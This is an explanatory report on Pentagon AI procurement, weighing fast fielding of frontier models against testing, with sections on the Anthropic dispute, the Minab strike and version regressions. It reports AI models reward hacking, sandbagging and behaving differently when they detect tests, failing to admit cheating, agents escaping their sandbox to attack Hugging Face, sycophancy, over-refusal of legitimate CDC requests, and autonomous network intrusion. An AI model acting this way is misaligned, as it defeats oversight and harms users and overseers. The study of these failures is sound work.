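Security testing accounts for some of the delay, but nobody has published how much. A former defense official told Nextgov that preparing a model for GenAI.mil was "arduous". Engineers have to find enough computers, keep track of users and their security conditions, and anticipate what people will ask for, which would take time even without any tests.

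Google says it was faster because its government customers use its commercial cloud, with software keeping their data separate. Some competitors use physically separate data centers, which Google says take longer to approve. Google has an interest in this explanation, but if it is right, the Pentagon can speed up deliveries by changing how it hosts models, without cutting any tests.

The gain from meeting the target would also be modest. Delivery in 30 days instead of eight weeks would have given staff Gemini 3.1 Pro 26 days earlier, and while they waited they had the previous Gemini, which might be only slightly worse. By contrast, pilots waiting for a new fighter may have to fly a decades-old one for years. A new model can occasionally be so much better that a month matters, and an old one may have security flaws that attackers already know about, but these are better reasons to hurry particular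 updates than to hurry every update.

### What the Pentagon is known to have tested

The best-documented tests concern security. Two agencies check a model before it is added to GenAI.mil. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could break into it or the model could escape it. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have all passed at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for sensitive but unclassified data.

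That approval is little evidence that a model gives good answers, since a model could protect every document and still summarize them wrongly. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that staff can't tell from the approval which model to use for a task.

According to the court record, the Pentagon has also tested how Claude behaves. Before each new Claude model went into operational use, the Pentagon and the companies hosting it ran evaluations. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, but the government didn't dispute it.

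This is a real safeguard, and the evidence suggests the Pentagon tested each new version before switching users to it. But a good answer to a sample prompt doesn't show how an analyst will use the model in the middle of the night with incomplete information. In its account, the court doesn't say whether ordinary users took part, how many prompts the evaluators tried or what would have counted as a failure.

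A small incident in 2025 shows why it matters to test a model on its users' own tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but the commercial version's safeguards were not designed for its work. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency. A trial with the agency's own staff and questions would probably have revealed the problem at the start.

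The Pentagon's independent test office could have looked for such problems, but Hegseth had ordered the cuts to its staff weeks before the Pentagon signed its frontier AI contracts. The office had regained only some of the lost positions by January 2026, when Hegseth set the 30-day target. The cuts left fewer independent experts to advise on a technology that the Pentagon had little experience testing. Even without the cuts, the office might not have tested GenAI.mil, because it concentrates on major programs.

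Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a more basic objection. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she and two colleagues argued that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, partly because developers train them on enormous amounts of public data that an adversary could tamper with. They concluded that the military might need to keep its AI systems separate from commercial models altogether.

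A Pentagon official told Nextgov that the military's ChatGPT already runs in an environment built to be separate from the commercial one, and OpenAI says it doesn't train its public models on data from GenAI.mil. These measures protect the military's data from outsiders, but they don't remove anything harmful that a model may have learned before the military received it. A military that built its own models from scratch, however, would probably fall far behind the commercial frontier, and its data could contain errors too. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest for weapons and targeting, where a hidden flaw could do the most damage.

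### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over what Claude could be used for. In the fall of 2025, while they were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

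Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company for an exception to its restrictions. Anthropic replied that it has no technical means of reaching a model once the military has deployed it.

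On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and signed the formal decision on March 3. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under two different laws.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models and was arguing instead that it did not trust Anthropic.

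In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

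On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

Part of this dispute is about who decides what a model is ready for. Hegseth's memo requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", but a lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do reliably. Anthropic knows a good deal about how Claude fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons was useful technical information. But the Pentagon knows its missions better, and a commander can't plan on using a tool whose maker might object. The Pentagon could keep the decision for itself and still require a test for each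 dangerous use, which the "any lawful use" clause doesn't do.

### What it took to replace Claude

The dispute also became an unplanned test of how hard it is to replace a model. The Pentagon considered Anthropic a security risk but couldn't do without its model immediately. Hegseth told the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Then, on March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by September 1.

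No replacement was ready for classified work. The eight agreements came in May, and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael saying on September 10 that "about 90%" of the work had moved. Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, had switched "months ago", and Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of September.

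The move would therefore take almost seven months. That is quick for weapons buying, in which some F-35s still have unresolved faults after 15 years, but slow for the AI industry, where a developer may release two or three new versions in that time. Michael gave no cost in dollars. Much of the work was probably in the systems around the model, because the military and its contractors had built Claude into their own software.

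The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. Even a routine update therefore needs many of the checks that a new supplier's model would need, though it should still be easier than changing developers.

Michael says the result has "been great" and that people using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, so this isn't neutral evidence, and Grok's speed doesn't show that it is accurate. An official who spoke anonymously complained that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, such as the lack of AI inside the email inbox, so this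 comparison isn't a fair test of the models either.

Michael also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. The Air Force's early missile program avoided that mistake by paying for alternatives to each difficult component. Having several models makes it easier to drop one that fails or falls behind. Kahn argued that users also learn how the models differ by comparing their answers.

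It also means more testing. If three developers each release four versions a year, the Pentagon has to evaluate an average of one new version a month on every important task. The F-35 program has a similar problem with its several configurations. If the Pentagon doesn't hire more testers, it will have to test each version less thoroughly or deliver it later.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

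The most serious questions about military AI so far come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's order to stop using Claude. American forces used Maven, which gathers intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

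One American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and also says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

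No public evidence shows that early fielding of an AI model caused the Minab strike. It isn't publicly known whether a model helped select the school. If the main cause was outdated intelligence, more testing of the model might have changed nothing, because even a reliable model can give a wrong answer from old information. If officers ignored a warning, that failure could have happened without AI.

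Too much reliance on AI would be more relevant to when to field it. A realistic operational test can measure how often tired people under pressure accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams work at once and planners may have studied some of the targets for months.

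To judge whether the military fielded the system too early, outsiders would need to know which model version Maven was running and what part it played in choosing the target. They would also need to know whether anyone had tested that version with real targeting staff at wartime speed, and what the test found.

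## Experiments on how AI models change between versions

Experiments suggest that testing one version of a model only partly shows how the next will behave, so it matters which version Maven was running. A new version usually does about as well as the old one on average, or better. But it often gets things wrong that the old one got right, and occasionally it has a dangerous ability that earlier tests gave little sign of.

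### What breaks when a model improves

Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. A model's average score can rise despite many regressions. If the old version answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and the new one answers 85, the new version may have fixed 12 wrong answers and gotten 7 questions wrong that the old one got right, leaving users whose work depends on those 7 worse off.

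The problem drew wide attention in 2023, when researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become far worse at recognizing prime numbers over three months. Critics noticed that the first version of the study had tested only primes. GPT-4 had gone from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime", so its default answer had changed more than its ability. Those models are obsolete, but a change in a model's default answers can still disrupt work that depends on them.

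*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how often answers from three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 met particular requirements. Most results held steady or improved after an update, but 22.9 percent got worse. Among requirements that the user's instructions had left unstated, 5.9 percent got worse by more than 20 percent, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was on average 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

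Users rarely write down everything they depend on. A logistics officer may never have asked for delivery dates but rely on them because the summaries always list them. If an update drops the dates, a test based on the officer's written instructions won't detect the change.

Software that passes all its tests with one AI model can fail some of them after an update. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a search product, Tursio, that uses a model to turn employees' questions into database queries. Its developers had a large set of automatic tests, all of which passed with GPT-4-32k, but only 98 percent passed with the newer GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent with GPT-4.5-preview. The developers had adjusted their instructions until the old model passed every test, so almost any other model would have done less well, and the lower scores don't show that the newer models were worse. A military office that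 has spent months adapting its instructions to one model would be in the same position.

How much an update breaks also depends on the instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge how relevant documents were to search queries, a task similar to sorting intelligence reports. It counted a regression when the old version agreed with a human judge and the new one didn't. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8 percent with a simple prompt and 11.5 percent with one that used a detailed scoring guide. Minor updates could be steadier, though less so with the scoring guide. Going back to the old version could break more than the update had, because users lost the new version's improvements.

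A buyer could save a lot of testing by predicting which answers an update would make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a way to do this across six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing how the two versions rated the same answer worked better. No single signal worked everywhere, so a buyer would still need testing to find out which one suited each task.

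### A sudden jump in hacking ability

In these studies, most results held after an update. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a much larger change. The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. It had left a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but left none in this one. It then had three OpenAI models try to break in without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the median times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

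| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

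Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test conditions, several of which favored the models:

- The testers turned off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking.
- The network had automated defenses, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.
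- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search.

The models also had no internet access. The result is therefore good evidence of what the two Astra models can do, but doesn't show that they could enter a defended military network unnoticed.

The comparison also exaggerates how much changed from one version to the next. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between products rather than generations. The institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same Sol model with GPT-6 Astra on other hacking tests and found a large but less dramatic improvement. On one set of tests, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent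 on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

Long tasks can make steady progress look sudden. An easier network the institute used earlier required 32 steps. A model that completes each step 90 percent of the time and can't retry would finish all 32 about 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 72 percent of the time. Real attacks are more forgiving because a model can try again, but a tester who counts only finished attacks may still get little warning.

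Counting completed steps gives more information than counting only finished attacks. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had never finished the 32-step attack but had completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack three times in ten.

A later checkpoint, or saved state, of Mythos Preview completed that attack in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The model may have improved, but ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to tell. If both checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time.

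Outsiders sometimes test a slightly different version from the one customers receive. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released it days later with tighter safeguards. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same version that Anthropic released.

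For the Pentagon, the jump matters most in the National Security Agency's checks on whether a model could escape from GenAI.mil. If the agency checked an environment against a model that couldn't break into a well-protected network, it would have to repeat the check before the environment hosted a successor that could.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

An agent may complete its task by cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

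The table combines Faisal's figures with those in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026.

| Maker | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
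| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Google's models range from 8 to almost 63 percent, so a buyer can infer little from the maker's name. Some of that spread is due to differences in model size rather than age. The figures are also imprecise, with a confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

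A model that rarely cheats can still be unsafe in other ways. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. An enemy could use this attack against an intelligence agency. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting such attacks.

A new version of a model can cheat about as often as earlier ones on one set of tasks and unusually often on another. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of 475 runs, according to The Decoder. Its two successors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 11.4 and 12.6 percent of runs, differences that chance could explain. But METR, another independent tester, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had previously evaluated, Forkast reports.

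The institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. Its researchers suspect that the cause is how developers train the models, according to CyberScoop. If so, a buyer who learns that a new version is more capable still doesn't know whether it cheats more. But a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from the isolated computers that were supposed to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers.

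### Two updates that went wrong in public

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company failed to catch this behavior before release. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

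The update had done well on OpenAI's automatic tests of ability and behavior, and a small group of users had tried it and liked it. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on dangerous subjects such as suicide. But no test required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI's written principles discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but managers released it because the measurements were favorable.

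The update also combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. OpenAI now thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The DIVAD gun's parts had similarly worked separately but caused problems when combined.

User trials were a poor safeguard because users liked the fault. The same could happen in a headquarters. Maven users reportedly preferred the newer ChatGPT models, but a planning officer may also like an assistant that praises a bad plan.

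The second failure involved Grok, xAI's model, which answers users on the social network X. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that Grok posted antisemitic comments in July 2025 that drew widespread condemnation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update late on July 7 to the software around the model. The update had brought back old instructions about how Grok should treat users' posts, and it was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI days later.

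If xAI's account is right, the fault was in the instructions, so a test of the model alone would have missed it. Only a test of the complete system after that change could have caught it. The Decoder doubted xAI's explanation, pointing out that Musk had openly wanted a politically provocative model and that xAI published little about how it trained and controlled Grok. An outside buyer would have had trouble telling which account was correct.

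Neither episode is much evidence about the models now on GenAI.mil, which are much newer. Both companies also fixed their products within days. But hundreds of millions of people could have used the faulty GPT-4o before OpenAI withdrew it.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a missile, an AI model can sometimes tell a test from real use. Tests often look artificial, with invented companies, tidy files and an obvious temptation to break a rule. Researchers have seen models reason about what a test is probably measuring and adjust their behavior accordingly. If a model behaves well mainly when it seems to be under observation, it will behave better in tests than in real use.

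Models are not always good at gaming tests. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. Forkast reports that in about 70 percent of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was entirely wrong about what the test was measuring. This is only slightly reassuring, because a model that guesses wrong still behaves differently than it would at work, and the testers can't easily tell in which direction the result is off.

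Testers can't rely on a model to admit afterward that it cheated. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and said that cheating was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Testers can also read the notes that many models write while working on a problem, but a model may recognize that it is being tested without writing anything about it.

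Models' ability to recognize tests also weakens comparisons between versions. If a new version scores better than the old one, it may behave better, or it may only be better at recognizing when it is being tested. Published test questions cause a related problem because they can end up in the next model's training data, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

### How many trials each version needs

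Even if a model treats every test as real work, showing that it rarely fails takes many trials. Suppose it fails at a task with probability *p*, and each trial is independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs enough trials that a model failing exactly 1 percent of the time would get through them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

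0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the model fails once, the tester needs 473 trials to support the same claim that its failure rate is below 1 percent. A model that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. A buyer who doesn't want to keep rejecting good versions therefore has to plan a larger test.

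Showing that a model *can* do something takes far fewer trials than showing that it does so reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs prove that it can break into that network. But they show only, with 95 percent confidence, that it succeeds at least 78 percent of the time, which is alarming in an attacker but not good enough for a tool that soldiers must depend on.

The 299 trials also cover only the conditions the tester sampled. Asking the same question 299 times shows how reliably the model answers that question. If all the documents are in English and up to date, the trials provide little evidence of how reliably the model handles old documents in Persian.

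Every new version needs its own trials, and with three suppliers the Pentagon might face about one new version a month. Suppose it tests each version on ten tasks, with 299 trials per task, and each trial takes one person an hour. Each version would then need 2,990 hours of work. About 17 people working full time could finish within the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models, by which time the next version would be due.

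An organization of three million can afford 17 testers. But if each task has to work under ten conditions, such as missing data or an enemy's false reports, the Pentagon would need about 170, nearly four times the number of civilian positions in its independent test office at the start of 2026. Computers can run and score some trials overnight for very little money, so routine paperwork is much easier to test than work in which the tester has to watch people use the model's answers.

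Checking only whether the new version is worse than the old one can take even more trials. Under the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 2,300 trials of each version for an 80 percent chance of noticing that the failure rate had doubled from 1 to 2 percent. Running both versions on the same questions helps, as does focusing on those where mistakes would do the most harm. A minor update may deserve a shorter test than a new generation, but OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

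### People, data and pressure

Nearly all these experiments test a model without its users. Military staff work with classified reports full of abbreviations, contradictory sources and material that an enemy may have planted. Outside laboratories usually can't get this data, and they can't reproduce a headquarters where people are tired and lives depend on a quick decision. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British government center's early work to try frontier models in the real cyber defense of public bodies.

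Tests without users can favor the version that does worse in practice. Suppose an old version gets 5 percent of its answers wrong, and analysts who have learned to distrust it catch 80 percent of the errors. One answer in 100 is then wrong and goes unnoticed. A new version gets only 2 percent wrong, but the analysts trust it more and catch only 30 percent of its errors, so 1.4 answers in 100 are wrong and go unnoticed. The headquarters would then act on more wrong answers, even though a laboratory would correctly report that the new version makes fewer mistakes.

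## Which lessons carry over from weapons to AI models

The results of the weapon programs depended on a few factors, such as how much a retrofit cost and how long a flaw stayed hidden. The table compares a typical weapon with a frontier AI model that a developer or cloud company hosts for the military.

| What matters | Typical major weapon | Hosted frontier AI model | Effect on the case for early fielding |
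|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of changing a fielded copy | Often millions of dollars | Almost nothing per copy, but connected systems need checking | Stronger |
| Speed of obsolescence | Years or decades | Months | Stronger |
| Ability to reverse a release | Poor once the old equipment is gone | Good while the host keeps the old version | Stronger |
| Harm before discovery | Grows as the factory delivers units | Can begin everywhere on the same day | Weaker |
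| Control over the design | The buyer sets the requirements | The developer makes most of the choices | Weaker |
| Visibility of defects | Parts crack and missiles miss | A wrong answer can look like a right one | Weaker |
| Breadth of use | A few missions | Thousands of different tasks | Weaker |
| Number of suppliers | Usually one after the contract | Several | Stronger |

As many rows favor early fielding as count against it, but the rows don't matter equally for every use. Those in favor are mostly about money and time, while those against are mostly about harm, which varies far more from one use to another.

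Some of the entries also need qualifying. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but going back is that easy only while the old version still runs and nobody has rebuilt their software around the new one. Weapons can have hidden defects too, but inspectors could open a Polaris warhead and see the corrosion, whereas a summary may look normal even if the model has left out the one important sentence.

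The Pentagon now has far more suppliers to choose from for AI models than it had for the F-35. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that people building applications can choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals have also been calling small AI companies since the break with Anthropic. But this choice gives only limited protection against faults that the models share, because developers train them in similar ways on much of the same public text.

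Control over the design is harder to get. The Pentagon can demand "any lawful use", but Holland & Knight expects this to conflict with developers' usual safeguards and suggests that some companies may need to make separate military and commercial products. A separate version might suit the military better, but it would have fewer users, so the military would lose some of the benefit of millions of civilians finding the faults first.

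### What a cheap update leaves to do

If the F-35's early faults had been in a hosted AI model, the host could have replaced every copy at once. Most of the estimated $1.76 billion for retrofits would have been unnecessary, because nobody would have had to take a jet apart. The developer would still have had to find a working fix, and the buyer would still have had several tasks to do.

When a model is updated, someone has to check whatever depends on it. Users of GenAI.mil had built more than 100,000 agents by April 2026. If each took half an hour to check, the checking would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person. Most of those agents probably don't matter enough to check, but someone has to know which ones do. The Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing Claude because Claude was inside several systems, according to iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site citing the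 BBC.

The new version may also need security approval. Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. The Army may have to repeat the work, because approval for its office network doesn't cover computers in the field. A developer could release another version before the Army finished. Approving a platform once and then adding models to it should be faster. Gemini 3.1 Pro took only eight weeks to reach GenAI.mil.

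Users also have to adjust to each new version. Analysts who have learned that one version mishandles dates will look for bad dates in the next version's work and may overlook a new weakness. Managers can make this worse by requiring people to use the tool. One official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official reasonably wanted people to learn a new skill, but such a rule also makes the model's faults harder to avoid.

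No update can undo decisions that people have already made. On the day of the Minab strike, American databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Few weapons could improve so much within seven months, but the changes came too late for the people in the school, and Maven still can't correct the databases it draws on.

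### The case for speed

The Department of War memo argues that the military "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the leading developer changes monthly, perhaps even weekly. Rivals can use many of the same models, because developers sell them to the public and sometimes publish the weights. If the Pentagon spends six months approving a version, American troops may face an enemy already using the next one.

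Delay has drawbacks that people who want more testing often overlook. GAO points out that delays to the KC-46 tanker, for example, have forced the Pentagon to pay to keep 40- or 50-year-old aircraft flying. Delaying AI could do more harm. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can do it in four hours. Sankar's company sells the software, but the saving would be huge even if the claim were exaggerated tenfold.

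Early users also find faults that testers miss, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Military users could find the faults that arise in military work, which civilians are unlikely to notice.

Most of this is an argument for having a recent model, and a much weaker one for having the newest within 30 days. Sankar compared planning with AI to planning without it, and a headquarters that already has last spring's model would gain far less from this summer's. A short delay also lets the public do some of the testing. A customer who waited even a week before taking xAI's July 2025 update would have avoided Grok's antisemitic posts. Users are also poor at finding faults they like, as the flattery showed.

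The Pentagon could settle the matter by measuring how much better a new version does a particular military job than the one it replaces. The improvement probably varies a great deal between jobs. It may be too small to notice in routine letters but can be very large in hacking, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed.

### The case for testing first

Unlike a missile, a model can't be fully specified, because it has to answer whatever an analyst asks. No one can yet predict from a model's weights how it will behave in an untested situation. Tests are most of the evidence a buyer has, so skipping them is riskier for a model than for a truck.

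Heidy Khlaaf made a version of this argument about the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, in an interview that the AI Now Institute republished. Khlaaf said that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that it usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took over these contracts. Khlaaf also doubted that the models would meet the usual standards for critical military work. Developers have since replaced those models, which makes that judgment out of date but doesn't supply the missing assessment.

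If the host updates the model's version or standing instructions but keeps the product's name, officials may also keep relying on a test report about a system no longer in use. Khlaaf cited Grok's antisemitic posts as proof that a company can push its model toward a particular view, and argued that this gives companies too much control over military systems. The danger is smaller when the developer can't access the copy the military uses, as Anthropic says is the case with Claude.

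Courtney quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the government, as saying that attacks on AI currently outmatch the defenses. Courtney also warns that the Pentagon's manual for testing AI doesn't require testers to attack a model. A model could therefore pass its operational tests and still be easy for an enemy to fool.

Advocates of speed reasonably reply that armed forces already trust things they can't inspect. Instructors can't look into a pilot's brain, so they rely on exams and supervised flights, and they don't repeat the whole assessment each time the pilot learns something. And if a full assessment takes a year while developers release a version every four months, the military will always be about three versions behind, exposed to any security flaws that the newer versions have fixed.

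Comparing a model to a pilot is useful but incomplete. Every copy of a model has the same faults, just as the CE-II interceptors shared a flaw in their guidance units, whereas one pilot's bad habit doesn't ground the air force because other pilots make different mistakes. A model can also change much more in one update than a pilot does in a month.

The two sides could narrow their disagreement by finding out how well one version's test results predict the next version's behavior on the same task. In the published experiments, most results held after an update, but researchers found no single reliable way to predict which ones wouldn't. This supports repeating the important tests for every version without rebuilding the whole assessment each time. The Pentagon doesn't yet have a common standard for this retesting. Congress has ordered a department-wide framework, but Courtney says it isn't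 due until June 2027.

### Fielding by level of consequence

A buyer can also avoid choosing one speed for everything. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes three levels of certification:

- **Office tools**, such as chatbots and document summaries, would go through automated security scans and performance tests within 72 hours.
- **Mission support**, such as intelligence aids and logistics planning, would get a 15-day review. If one service had already certified the model, the others would check only how it fits their own systems.
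- **Safety-critical uses**, such as targeting and autonomous weapons, would need a full "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for a particular setting.

The lower two levels fit inside the Pentagon's 30-day target, so most of the department could get new models quickly while the dangerous uses were delayed. This is incremental delivery in GAO's sense if each use is held back until its own tests are done. It also assigns scarce testers to the uses where they can prevent the most harm.

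The deadlines might not be realistic. The ten-task test would take about 17 people 30 days, so finishing it in 15 would take about 34. Courtney gives no cost estimates and expects the services to resist accepting one another's results. At present, if the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy can ignore the Air Force's tests and start over.

A deeper problem is that work moves between the levels. An analyst may use a lightly tested model to summarize reports about a building. Another office enters the summary in a database, and months later a planner uses the database to choose targets. Every step before the last looks like ordinary mission support, but a mistake in the summary could lead to a strike on civilians.

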